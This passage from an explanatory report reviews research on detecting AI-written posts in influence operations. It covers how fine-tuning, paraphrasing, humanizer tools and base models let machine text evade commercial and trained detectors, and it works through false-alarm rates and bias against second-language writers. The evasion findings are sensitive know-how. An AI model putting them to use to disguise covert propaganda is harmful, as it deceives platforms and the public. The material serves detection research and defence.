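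For the main comparison, GPT-4o summarized the topic and stance of each human tweet, and every model wrote a new tweet from that summary, so the human and machine posts matched in subject and opinion. The researchers then deleted all links and @mentions, because the fine-tuned models produced unconvincing ones and an operator could easily add real ones afterwards. A trained classifier was 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate on the fine-tuned models' posts when links and mentions were left in.

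### Detection with and without samples from the model

A defender's best case is to have thousands of posts known to come from the operator's model. Dawkins and colleagues simulated this by training a RoBERTa classifier on posts from each model and testing it on other posts from the same model. They also tested the commercial detector GPTZero as any customer would use it. Half of the test posts were human, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The ranges in the table cover the two fine-tuned versions of each model.

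| Generating model | Trained classifier, accuracy | Trained classifier, share caught at 1% false positives | GPTZero, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untuned | 99% | 99% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 84–86% | 40–43% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80–84% | 27–43% | 50–52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untuned | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 74–78% | 14–16% | 50–51% |
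| GPT-4o, untuned | over 99% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 72% | 12–13% | 49–50% |

Fine-tuning lowers the detection rate at a strict threshold much more than it lowers overall accuracy. A classifier with 80% accuracy missed nearly three quarters of the posts from the more heavily tuned Llama-3-8B when its false positive rate was set to 1%. It still flagged those posts 27 times as often as human ones, which is more useful if a platform can combine many posts from one source.

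GPTZero's accuracy of about 50% means it classified nearly all the fine-tuned posts as human. In the test with untuned GPT-4o-mini, it made so few mistakes that it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 6% of the human tweets. If it flagged human tweets at the same rate in the other tests, it must have flagged a similarly small share of the fine-tuned posts.

Among the ready-made detectors, only GPTZero's failure can fairly be attributed to fine-tuning, because it worked on untuned text. The others are weaker evidence about fine-tuning because they already did badly on tweets. Binoculars, with its published threshold, scored 57% on untuned GPT-4o and at most 61% on fine-tuned text. An older OpenAI detector scored 38% on untuned GPT-4o, which is worse than chance.

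A platform has no labelled samples of a private model's output, but it might suspect which model the operator started from. It could then download that model, generate tweets and train a classifier on them. Dawkins and colleagues found that this barely works. Classifiers trained on posts from untuned models scored between 50% and 56% on posts from fine-tuned models, even when both came from the same base model. The classifier trained on untuned Llama-3-8B scored 51% on both fine-tuned versions of that model but 98% on untuned GPT-4o. Fine-tuning Llama on a few hundred tweets therefore reduced this classifier's accuracy more than switching to a different company's model did.

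Fine-tuning could weaken the otherwise sensible approach of Gromadzki and colleagues, who trained separate detectors for individual language models and for families of related models. A Llama-family detector trained on ordinary Llama output could miss text from a Llama model fine-tuned on tweets.

The defender can also imitate the operator by fine-tuning a model on tweets. Classifiers trained on the output of one fine-tuned model scored between 60% and 78% on the output of another. Dawkins and colleagues treat this as a failure because the classifiers did better when trained on samples from the exact model, and they conclude that detection isn't feasible while that model stays private. Their conclusion seems a little too pessimistic, since a few cents' worth of fine-tuning raised scores on the two versions of Llama-3-8B from 51% to 71% or 77% when the training text came from the other version.

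But those numbers are probably near the upper limit for this approach, because all the fine-tuned models learned from the same collection of tweets and answered the same prompts. A real defender would have to guess what training text and prompts the operator used, and an operator targeting Brazilian farmers or French pensioners would use quite different ones.

A platform can get close to the best case after it has caught part of an operation by other means. The confirmed accounts' posts are labelled samples from the operator's model, and the classifiers in the main tests needed only 6,000 machine-written posts each. A classifier trained on the confirmed posts could help find the rest of the operation, but not the first accounts, whose posts it needs for training. It could also make errors on posts from outside the community it learned from. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026)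 reports that strong trained classifiers can label human text from unfamiliar sources as machine-written with high confidence.

### When a sister model is a worse guide than the original

A statistical detector's best measurement model is the one that generated the text. If that model is private, a close relative seems the obvious substitute. Dawkins and colleagues had ideal relatives available, because the two fine-tuned versions of each Llama share the same starting weights, training procedure and source of tweets, and differ only in how many tweets they were trained on.

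The table shows how well Fast-DetectGPT separated human from machine posts, measured by AUROC.

| Generating model | Measured with the same model | Measured with its sister | Measured with the untuned original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 800 tweets | 0.815 | 0.690 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2,000 tweets | 0.772 | 0.640 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B, 800 tweets | 0.810 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2,000 tweets | 0.796 | 0.672 | 0.689 |

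In three of the four cases, the sister was a worse measurement model than the untuned original. This is surprising, because the sister had learned to write tweets and the original had not. In Dawkins and colleagues' tables, however, the sister did slightly better than the original in all four cases with plain log-likelihood, by about 0.02, and with log-rank, by a similar or smaller margin. This contradicts their statement that the sister was also worse with the other statistical detectors. So a sister model isn't reliably worse than the freely available original, but it is hardly any better, and both are much worse than the exact model.

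This is probably because each round of fine-tuning changes the probabilities differently. The sister model picks up the general style of tweets, which should help, but it also picks up quirks that the generating model lacks. Fast-DetectGPT may be more sensitive to these quirks because it uses the measurement model twice, once to score the actual words and once to work out which alternatives to expect. Dawkins and colleagues did not test this explanation. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) also found in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* that detectors of this kind depend heavily on the choice of measurement model.

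For the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose weights only OpenAI has, no available measurement model raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC above 0.66.

Even with access to the exact model, a platform would detect few posts this short. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT caught between 3% and 7% of the fine-tuned Llama posts using the model that wrote them. Log-likelihood, the oldest and simplest of these scores, caught between 9% and 15%.

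### Rewriting human tweets instead

Many detection benchmarks contain machine paraphrases of human posts, so Dawkins and colleagues made some for comparison. Each untuned model rewrote a human tweet, then rewrote the result, and then rewrote that second version.

Repeated paraphrasing made the posts easier to detect. The trained classifier's accuracy on GPT-4o's paraphrases rose from 90% after one round to 94% after three, and on Llama-3.2-1B's from 93% to 99%. Each round probably replaces more of the person's wording with the model's own. (Here the model paraphrases a human text. Paraphrasing a machine text to hide its origin is a different procedure.)

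In another test, the models received one human tweet and wrote ten new posts with the same message. This is a more plausible way to run a campaign, because one request yields ten posts. The classifier's accuracy was between 87% and 92%, lower than the 99% for posts written from a topic alone but higher than for posts from any fine-tuned model.

At the strict threshold of 1% false positives, the classifier caught only 29% of the posts that untuned GPT-4o wrote from a human example, about as low as its detection rate for the more heavily tuned Llama-3-8B. For the two untuned Llamas the figure was around 70%, so a self-hosting operator with a small model gains less from prompting with a human example instead of fine-tuning.

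### What changes in the wording

Dawkins and colleagues also compared the posts feature by feature on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means every machine post has more of a feature than every human post and 0 means no consistent difference. For emojis, untuned GPT-4o scored 0.92. It also wrote longer tweets than people did, about 210 characters against 140, and appeared to use more contractions, though the software may have missed contractions that people wrote without apostrophes.

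Fine-tuning removed most of these differences. The emoji value fell to 0.05, and the average length dropped to about 150 characters. The fine-tuned models also produced profanity again, at close to the human rate of roughly 3.5%, although the training tweets had been mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter.

Some habits were specific to one model. Untuned Llama-3-8B began many posts with "Can't believe" and used slang such as "omg" and "ppl" where people preferred "lol" and "u". Fine-tuning reduced the slang differences too. Untuned GPT-4o used more hashtags than people did, but fine-tuning overcorrected and the tuned version used fewer. The researchers left hashtags in the test posts, so this difference may be part of what the trained classifier could still detect.

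People could not make up for the detectors' failures. The researchers recruited 250 Americans through a crowdwork site and showed them a mix of human and GPT-4o tweets. Participants who saw the untuned model's tweets classified 61.2% correctly, compared with 53.9% for those who saw the fine-tuned model's tweets and 50% for guessing. Participants expected machine tweets to be formal and grammatical, with too many emojis and hashtags. Those cues helped them recognize the untuned model's tweets but misled them about the fine-tuned model's.

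These averages may understate what an attentive reader can do, because the participants were crowdworkers paid $2 for the task. To catch careless participants, the researchers planted two tweets that no person would write, one of which began "As an AI assistant". They excluded everyone who labelled at least one of these as human, which was more than a third of the participants, but a professional investigator might still do better than those who remained.

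### Open-weight models on three platforms

The Dawkins experiment covers English tweets and models from 2024. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They found that machine posts remain "clearly distinguishable" from human ones and that fine-tuning sometimes makes them easier to detect, which seems to contradict the Dawkins experiment.

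The researchers had models write one-sentence replies in the name of particular users, starting with a plain request and adding one aid at a time. A description of the user's personality didn't help. Ten of the user's earlier replies lowered a trained classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and related older posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning, added last, made several instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it made some others considerably easier to detect, especially true base models.

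The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest, with nearly the same detection accuracy. In the best configurations, Pagan and colleagues' classifier was still about 75% to 85% accurate on the models that were hardest to detect, and Dawkins and colleagues' classifier was 80% to 86% accurate on the fine-tuned Llamas. The studies differ on how much of the evasion comes from fine-tuning, and much of that difference can be explained by their designs. Dawkins and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with one that was given only a topic, while Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned models that already had a page of the user's own writing in the prompt. Examples and fine-tuning both show the model how people write, so fine-tuning probably adds less when the prompt already includes examples.

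Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on output from the same models they tested it on. Their "clearly distinguishable" result therefore applies to a defender who already has plenty of samples from the model. The classifiers in the Dawkins experiment also stayed well above chance under that condition. The Pagan result does not show that a platform can detect a private model it has never seen.

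Pagan and colleagues still found traces of AI writing, mainly in emotional tone, whatever aid they gave the models. A reply's toxicity remained one of the best clues on X and Reddit, and its average word length became the leading clue on all three platforms. To test deliberate evasion, the researchers had each model write 20 drafts and used a second classifier to pick the one most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered the first classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but never to 50%.

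They also found that the more human-sounding replies were less similar in meaning to what the real user had written, which they present as a trade-off between sounding human and matching the user's meaning. This is a serious problem for social scientists who want to simulate a person. An influence operator, however, wants a post to carry the operator's own message, and the experiment did not measure whether the replies could do that.

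It is unclear whether larger models are harder to detect. In the Dawkins experiment, the larger model of each pair was harder to detect after fine-tuning, but Pagan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more human-like than the small models.

### German posts, longer texts and newer detectors

*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 8B, a newer open-weight model, on German and English replies to political posts on X. The classifier sorted replies into three groups: human, fine-tuned and merely prompted. Its F1 score for each group combines the share of that group's texts it finds with how often it is right when it names that group. The best-balanced version scored 0.83 in German and 0.80 in English for prompted replies, compared with 0.69 and 0.64 for fine-tuned replies.

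As in the Dawkins experiment, fine-tuning made detection harder, and this held in a second language. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, since sorting into three groups is harder than sorting into two, and Münker and colleagues used a simpler kind of classifier with only 1,000 examples per group in each language. Using only word counts, the classifier scored 0.50 on fine-tuned English replies and 0.78 on prompted ones. Prompted text is recognizable by its vocabulary, and fine-tuning removes much of that signal.

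Tweets are hard for every detector, and fine-tuning may make longer texts hard to detect too. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models write literary excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. With ordinary prompts, Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts and GPTZero 91%. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors, at a median cost of $81 per author, including generating the excerpts. Pangram flagged 3% of the resulting excerpts and GPTZero flagged none.

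Neither detector had become generally more lenient, and neither flagged any of the human excerpts. Both used a strict threshold of 0.9, and a lower one might have caught more.

The most troubling result for commercial detectors is that Pangram missed almost everything from fine-tuned versions of a commercial model whose ordinary output it caught easily. In its developers' tests, it had caught nearly all texts from unfamiliar open-weight models. A detector can therefore work very well on new models from AI companies and still fail on a privately fine-tuned version of an old one. However, the excerpts were literary prose, and each fine-tuned model imitated a single author with a distinctive style. OpenAI also hosted the fine-tuned models, and the researchers had found the open-weight Llama 3.1 poor at following long instructions.

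Detectors have improved since. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), version 4.1 of Pangram caught 96.7% of fully machine-written documents and flagged no human-written ones. But the earlier version did equally well on ordinary AI text and still missed 97% of the fine-tuned excerpts, so a high overall score doesn't show that version 4.1 can detect fine-tuned text. According to its title, a 2026 analysis by Jaeho Lee for Epoch AI, cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), found that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors. This supports the earlier results only loosely, because a model can be made to imitate an author by prompting as well as by fine-tuning.

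Detectors trained on Chinese or Kazakh text also worked well on models they had not seen. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, found that detectors trained on its data were only slightly worse on two commercial models outside that data, Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that public detectors, including two that Dawkins and colleagues had used, missed machine-generated Kazakh text and flagged human writing as machine-generated. A classifier trained on Kazakh text reached an AUROC of 0.984 on four models it had not seen.

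Developers can largely handle a new language or a new commercial model by collecting more text, but they can't collect text from a model that its owner keeps private. Geng and Poibeau argue more broadly that detectors are usually built to catch only a subset of what language models can write, most likely the kind that common, direct prompts produce. A fine-tuned model's posts can fall outside that subset even when the original model's posts are in every detector's training set.

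### Fine-tuned models in real operations

All of this evidence comes from experiments. CopyCop's operator said he wanted to fine-tune a model on TASS articles. If he did, the experiment with literary authors would be the closest comparison, because his model would also write longer texts in one consistent style. But news prose is much more uniform than a novelist's, so a model that imitated it might keep more of the regularities that detectors look for.

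CopyCop is thought to use uncensored models, which are trained to remove refusals, not to imitate human style. This training may leave the assistant's way of writing mostly intact, in which case CopyCop's rewritten articles could be about as easy to detect as ordinary Llama output. None of these experiments included an uncensored model, but detector developers could test both suspected variants, which are free to download.

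## Paraphrased text and text from base models

An operator can also leave the generating model unchanged and have a second model rewrite its output. If the first model writes "The ministry announced on Monday that it would close the bridge for repairs", the second might turn that into "Repairs will shut the bridge, officials said on Monday". The words and their order change, but the meaning stays much the same.

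Paraphrasing with a second model hurts statistical detectors because the generating model picked each word for being probable at that point, and the new words may not be. DetectGPT has a further weakness because altering a text that has already been rewritten makes less difference. Paraphrasing also removes some of the phrasing that a trained classifier learned to recognize, though the second model may add other phrasing that the classifier also recognizes.

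### DIPPER and the search of stored outputs

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on novels with more than one English translation, so it learned to turn one translation of a paragraph into another with the same meaning in different words. At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of texts from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, but only 4.6% after DIPPER's heaviest rewriting. By an automatic measure, about 94% of those rewrites were closer in meaning to the original than the average pair of human paraphrases are to each other.

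The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because the detectors of 2023 were poor at detecting even ordinary AI text. GPTZero caught 14% of the GPT-2 XL texts before any rewriting, and DetectGPT caught 14% of the texts from a larger model, OPT-13B.

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defense that relies on what rewriting leaves alone, the meaning. The AI company stores every output of its model. Software converts each stored output i into a list of numbers yᵢ that represents its meaning, does the same for a suspicious text y, and looks for the closest match:

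score = maxᵢ (y · yᵢ) / (|y| |yᵢ|)

If the score passes a threshold, the text probably came from that company's model. An older search method called BM25, which compares the words themselves, worked even better, probably because most paraphrases keep names and technical terms.

With 15 million stored outputs and a false positive rate of 1%, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. It found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when given only 20 words, and the results leveled off at around 50 words. The storage needs seemed manageable, at an estimated 5 terabytes a month for ChatGPT in 2023. But a service that answers millions of requests a day would produce 15 million outputs in a few days, and the detection rate on Wikipedia-style text had already dropped from 90% as the store grew from 1 million outputs to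 15 million.

This defense doesn't help with a self-hosted model, because the company that trained it never receives the outputs and so can't store or search them. Krishna and colleagues list this as a limitation, using Meta's LLaMA as the example.

For an operation like CopyCop, though, an investigator has a partial substitute. Its model rewrites articles from real news outlets, so the investigator could search the published news for the originals. A match would show only that a site had copied its news, which many badly run but genuine sites also do. A search based on shared words would miss articles that the model had translated, and it would find nothing for the fabricated stories.

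### Base models look human to commercial detectors

Some AI text passes as human without being rewritten. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) took 256 human-written and 256 AI-written passages from existing benchmarks, all document-style prose such as news, books, scientific abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They had a model continue from the first sentence of each passage and gave GPTZero and Pangram only the continuation. The table shows the average probability of being human that each detector gave to Llama-3-8B's continuations of the human-written openings.

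| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gap was similar for Qwen3-8B and for AI-written openings, although human openings made the continuations look slightly more human.

Xu and colleagues concluded that these detectors mainly pick up traces of the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and that they also respond to the context in which a model writes. This is plausible because people wrote nearly all the text a base model learns from, while the later training rewards one particular way of answering.

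*Do LLMs write like humans?*, a 2024 comparison of grammar and rhetoric, attributes a dense, noun-heavy style to instruction tuning. It gives the example of a sentence by an instruction-tuned Llama model that contains "deforestation", "destruction", "pollution" and "consumption". The Llama base models used features of this style at rates closer to those of human writers.

Xu and colleagues' best evidence for their explanation is a control experiment. They further trained the instruction-tuned models, whose text the detectors had recognized, on ordinary educational web pages. This restored much of the human score, even though the training didn't involve a detector. The result also suggests why GPTZero missed nearly all of the fine-tuned tweets in Dawkins and colleagues' experiment. Training on people's posts may have weakened the assistant style as well as teaching the models to tweet.

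Anyone who can self-host can download a base model, so this is a real gap in detection. But base models are awkward to use because they don't reliably follow requests like those in CopyCop's scripts. No public evidence links CopyCop or the other operations described earlier to a base model. Xu and colleagues also tested only document-style prose, which is much closer to a fake news site's articles than to comments on X.

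### Why rewriting exposes some texts and hides others

Experiments on rewriting seem to contradict each other. Baidya and colleagues told a small instruction-tuned Qwen model to rewrite ChatGPT's answers with varied sentence lengths and a less formal tone, which made them easier to detect. A second, heavier round, which allowed small grammatical slips, moved the answers toward the detectors' threshold but not clearly into the human range. Dawkins and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing also made human tweets easier to detect. However, rewriting with DIPPER hid AI text from DetectGPT. Xu and colleagues also found that when a model kept close to ordinary human text rewrote AI text, the result scored as more human on GPTZero and Pangram but lost some of its meaning.

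The base-model finding resolves most of this, because each rewrite makes the text more like the rewriting model's usual output. An assistant model makes even a human-written tweet read more like assistant prose. DIPPER was trained on literary translations, so its paraphrases moved closer to that style.

A failed attempt by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano for the same rewriting task through OpenAI's service, and the human scores of its rewrites quickly fell and stayed low. They suspect that the service mixes in some assistant training, but they couldn't check. Pangram missed nearly all of the literary excerpts from Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned ChatGPT, so models tuned through OpenAI's service don't always keep their assistant style.

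The explanation is also incomplete, because some commercial rewriting tools are assistant models with special instructions, and commercial rewriting tools as a group have done well at evading GPTZero.

### Detectors trained on rewritten text

Companies sell such tools as "humanizers", mostly to students who want to hand in AI-written essays. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), who work for Pangram Labs, the maker of the Pangram detector, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers. Some of the tools inserted invented citations or nonsense. Even the best group damaged the writing; GPT-4o rated the rewrite more fluent than the original only 26% of the time.

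The researchers then trained a classifier on text rewritten by the best tools. They ran both human and AI documents through the tools and kept the original labels, so a human essay was still labeled "human" after a machine had rewritten it. This taught the classifier to ignore the rewriting instead of treating it as a sign of AI. Rewritten text made up less than 1% of the training data, though the classifier trained on each piece many times.

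In the table, the "baseline" is the same kind of classifier trained without any rewritten text. The test texts were student essays, many by people writing in a second language.

| Detector | False positive rate at its usual threshold | Rewritten AI text caught at that threshold | Rewritten AI text caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1.47% | 34.5% | 60.0% |
| Binoculars | 5.40% | 29.7% | 28.2% |
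| Baseline | 0.27% | 73.1% | 95.7% |
| DAMAGE | 3.40% | 97.5% | 98.3% |

At the classifiers' usual thresholds, DAMAGE caught far more rewritten text than the baseline, but it also wrongly flagged over twelve times as many human essays. The last column compares the two at the same false positive rate, where most of DAMAGE's advantage in catching rewritten text disappears. Training on rewritten text helped, but most of the apparent gain came from flagging more text of all kinds.

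Masrour and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by fine-tuning GPT-4o on rewrites that had fooled it. The detector still caught 93.2% of the fine-tuned model's output at its usual threshold. They think the underlying model leaves patterns that fine-tuning can't erase. This was a fairly easy test, since GPT-4o is an assistant model. The detector's training data included no text from base models, which they considered lower in quality and much less common in real use.

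### Pangram in 2026

Pangram has since greatly reduced its false positives. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, May 2026) reported false positive rates of 0.03% on news, 0.02% on English academic writing and 0.49% on poetry, along with better detection of rewritten text. The release also addressed text from the newest models, which had been getting past the detector more often. Pangram announced a more than fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7.

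Pangram 4 followed two months later. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai et al., 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures can't all come from the same test, because a detector that catches 99.66% of AI texts while flagging almost no human ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.996. In the company's test on the output of 13 common humanizers, Pangram 4 detected the AI writing in 98.83% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

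Outside tests also show low false positive rates on untouched human text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero among 200 human texts, although a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of 1%.

Two studies disagree about how well detectors catch AI text that a humanizer has rewritten. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago study, found that Pangram's miss rate stayed low on such text, while GPTZero missed about half or more of it in most genres. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that humanizers cut both detectors' detection rates for AI-written scientific abstracts to near zero. The choice of humanizers could easily explain the difference. A detector company can subscribe to the popular humanizers and train on their output, so its detector should do better against those than against ones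 it wasn't trained on.

Influence operators don't need to use a popular paraphrasing tool. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues expected a sophisticated adversary to run a private paraphraser, and Pangram can't buy samples of a private tool's output.

Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed, but it flagged 64% of them after an AI had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. Whether these are errors depends on the detector's purpose. A journal might want to know that an AI had edited the text, but a platform looking for covert propaganda would mostly find people who had asked a chatbot to fix their English.

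Detectors may be able to separate these cases better than their scores suggest. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) examined the numbers that Pangram 3.3.2 computes internally before it produces a score. Text from ten humanizers scored as more human than the same models' direct output. But the internal numbers for humanized text formed separate clusters, and a simple classifier using these numbers sorted texts into human, AI and humanized with 98% accuracy, even though Pangram had never received a "humanized" label. A future version could perhaps report rewriting as a separate category, so that an investigator would at least know someone had tried to disguise a text.

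The same method identified which of six model families had written a text with 91% accuracy. It might help determine whether CopyCop uses Llama, as Recorded Future's analysts guessed, although uncensoring a model could make the method less accurate.

Very little of this applies to short posts. Pangram intends its detector for long-form writing in complete sentences and requires at least 50 words, about twice the length of an average tweet.

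### Pangram 4 on base-model text

Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, checked whether Pangram 4 had closed the gap that Xu and colleagues found. They had six base models each continue 30 AI-written openings, then ran the continuations, each about 250 words, through the detector. It labelled 14 of Qwen3-8B's 30 texts as wholly or partly AI-written, 10 of Llama-3-8B's, 3 of Gemma-3-27B's and 1 of OLMo-2-32B's.

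The earlier Pangram had rated Llama-3-8B's text as almost certainly human, so this result looks like progress. But the two tests used different openings, and with only 30 texts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Larger base models imitate their training text more closely, and Pangram 4 detected almost none of the text from the two largest.

Dhingra and Pruthi report that Bradley Emi of Pangram acknowledged in August 2026 that base-model text is outside the scope of Pangram's detector. They urge detector companies to add such text to their training data, which would be cheap because anyone can download the models. Pagan and colleagues' experiment, which included base models, suggests that a classifier trained on a model's output can learn to recognize that model's posts. But base-model text resembles human text more closely than assistant text does, so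 a classifier that learns to flag it may also wrongly flag more human writing.

The problem may shrink somewhat, because developers now release fewer pure base models and increasingly mix assistant-style text into the early training. Dhingra and Pruthi suspect that this mixing is why Pangram 4 flagged Qwen3-8B most often. Older base models remain available, though.

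## False alarms on a platform, and what pooling many posts can recover

Most of the tests described so far used roughly equal numbers of human and machine texts. On a real platform, an influence operation writes a tiny share of the posts, so even a good detector's flags can be mostly false alarms.

### A million posts

As a hypothetical example, suppose an operation wrote 10,000 of a million posts and people wrote the other 990,000 themselves. A detector that catches 70% of the operation's posts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written posts would give the platform 7,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones.

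In general, let π be the operation's share of all posts, t the share of its posts that the detector flags, and f the share of genuine users' posts that it flags. Then:

share of flags that point to the operation = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Genuine users also post AI-written text, which raises f. If 10% of their posts are AI-written and the detector catches these at the same 70% rate, this adds 69,300 flags. These flags are correct, but they don't help anyone find the operation. Only about 8% of all flags are then on the operation's posts.

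| Genuine users' posts that are AI-written | False positive rate on human text | Flags on genuine users' posts | Share of flags that point to the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9,900 | 41% |
| 1% | 1% | 16,731 | 29% |
| 10% | 1% | 78,210 | 8% |
| 10% | 0% | 69,300 | 9% |
| 25% | 1% | 180,675 | 4% |

With 10% ordinary AI use, a detector that never flagged human text would raise the operation's share of flags only from 8% to 9%. On long English texts, false positives are already very rare. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that even Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged just one of 9,687 human-written English documents. But the documents in their collection averaged 751 words, and they left non-English texts out of this count because they suspected machine translation.

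The 70% detection rate in the example is high for short posts from a fine-tuned model. At a false positive rate of 1%, Dawkins and colleagues' classifier caught 27% of the posts from their more heavily tuned Llama-3-8B, even though it had trained on samples from that model. Most ordinary users probably use standard assistants, whose text is easier to detect. If a detector caught 27% of the operation's posts and 95% of the ordinary AI-written ones, less than 3% of the posts it flagged would come from the operation.

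Flags are much more reliable once other evidence has narrowed the search. In a set of posts where half come from the operation, about 90% of the original detector's flags would be on the operation's posts, even if ordinary users wrote 10% of theirs with AI.

### How much ordinary AI writing there is

The largest counts come from two detector companies, whose browser extensions scan posts as users scroll. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's extension flagged 18% of posts from July to October 2026. The rate was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X, and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports Pangram's results for about a million items of more than 50 words. Pangram flagged 10.0% of items on X and 11.6% of top-level posts on Reddit, but classified 98.1% of Reddit replies as human.

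Both companies sell detectors, and people who install such an extension may not see a typical feed. Still, their figures for X are close, so the 10% in the example is realistic for X, though too low for Facebook. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell a detector, found a similar share on the wider web. In July 2026, one in ten of 10,000 randomly chosen webpages showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing (Chavda, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*).

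Ordinary AI use is most common in long posts, which are also the posts detectors can judge most reliably. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*, Pangram's extension flagged 9% of X posts of 50 to 250 words and 29% of longer ones. On Reddit, it flagged 3% and 13%, respectively.

Political posts seem to contain less ordinary AI writing. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) ran Fast-DetectGPT on nine million longer comments posted in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. The monthly share of machine-written comments never rose above 1.28% in the politics community, but it reached 8.46% in the one for teenagers. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on LinkedIn, where the fifth of authors who used AI most wrote about politics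 in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who used it least.

People apparently prefer to argue about politics in their own words, which helps a platform that examines only political posts. At 1% ordinary AI use, about 29% of the flags in the example would be on the operation's posts. But the Reddit figures are old, and La Cava and colleagues deliberately used a strict threshold that misses much machine text, so the true share of AI text today is probably higher.

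### Who gets wrongly flagged

Detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts the best-known evidence, a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native English speakers had written for the TOEFL language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, so running a second or third detector from the set would not have cleared those writers.

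The main cause was low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate dropped to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI writing.

These were weak detectors by today's standards, and the bias isn't inevitable. Schnell also describes detectors that Jiang and colleagues built specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test. Those detectors were almost perfect and didn't disadvantage non-native speakers. But Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 analysis in which every detector was still highly sensitive to the writer's level of English.

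Second-language writers may also be correctly flagged more often, because many of them ask a chatbot to fix their English. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found higher average AI scores for authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than for those in the United States and Britain. Heavier AI use or a biased detector could explain this, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Either way, a platform that uses a text detector to look for foreigners posing as locals will flag many genuine immigrants and other second-language writers.

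A constant bias cancels out if the platform compares writers with their own past. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar comparison for whole communities, which takes the rise in a community's average detector score over time and subtracts the rise in similar communities. A platform could do the same for long-standing accounts, but a new fake account has no past to compare.

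### The limit on any detector

Even the best detector is limited by how much machine text differs from human text. The usual measure of this difference is *total variation distance* (TV). TV is the largest gap, over all sets of possible texts, between the chance that a machine text falls in the set and the chance that a human text does. It is 0 if people and the machine produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

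The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the gap between its true and false positive rates can't exceed TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, averaged this bound over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, capping the true positive rate at 1, and got a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

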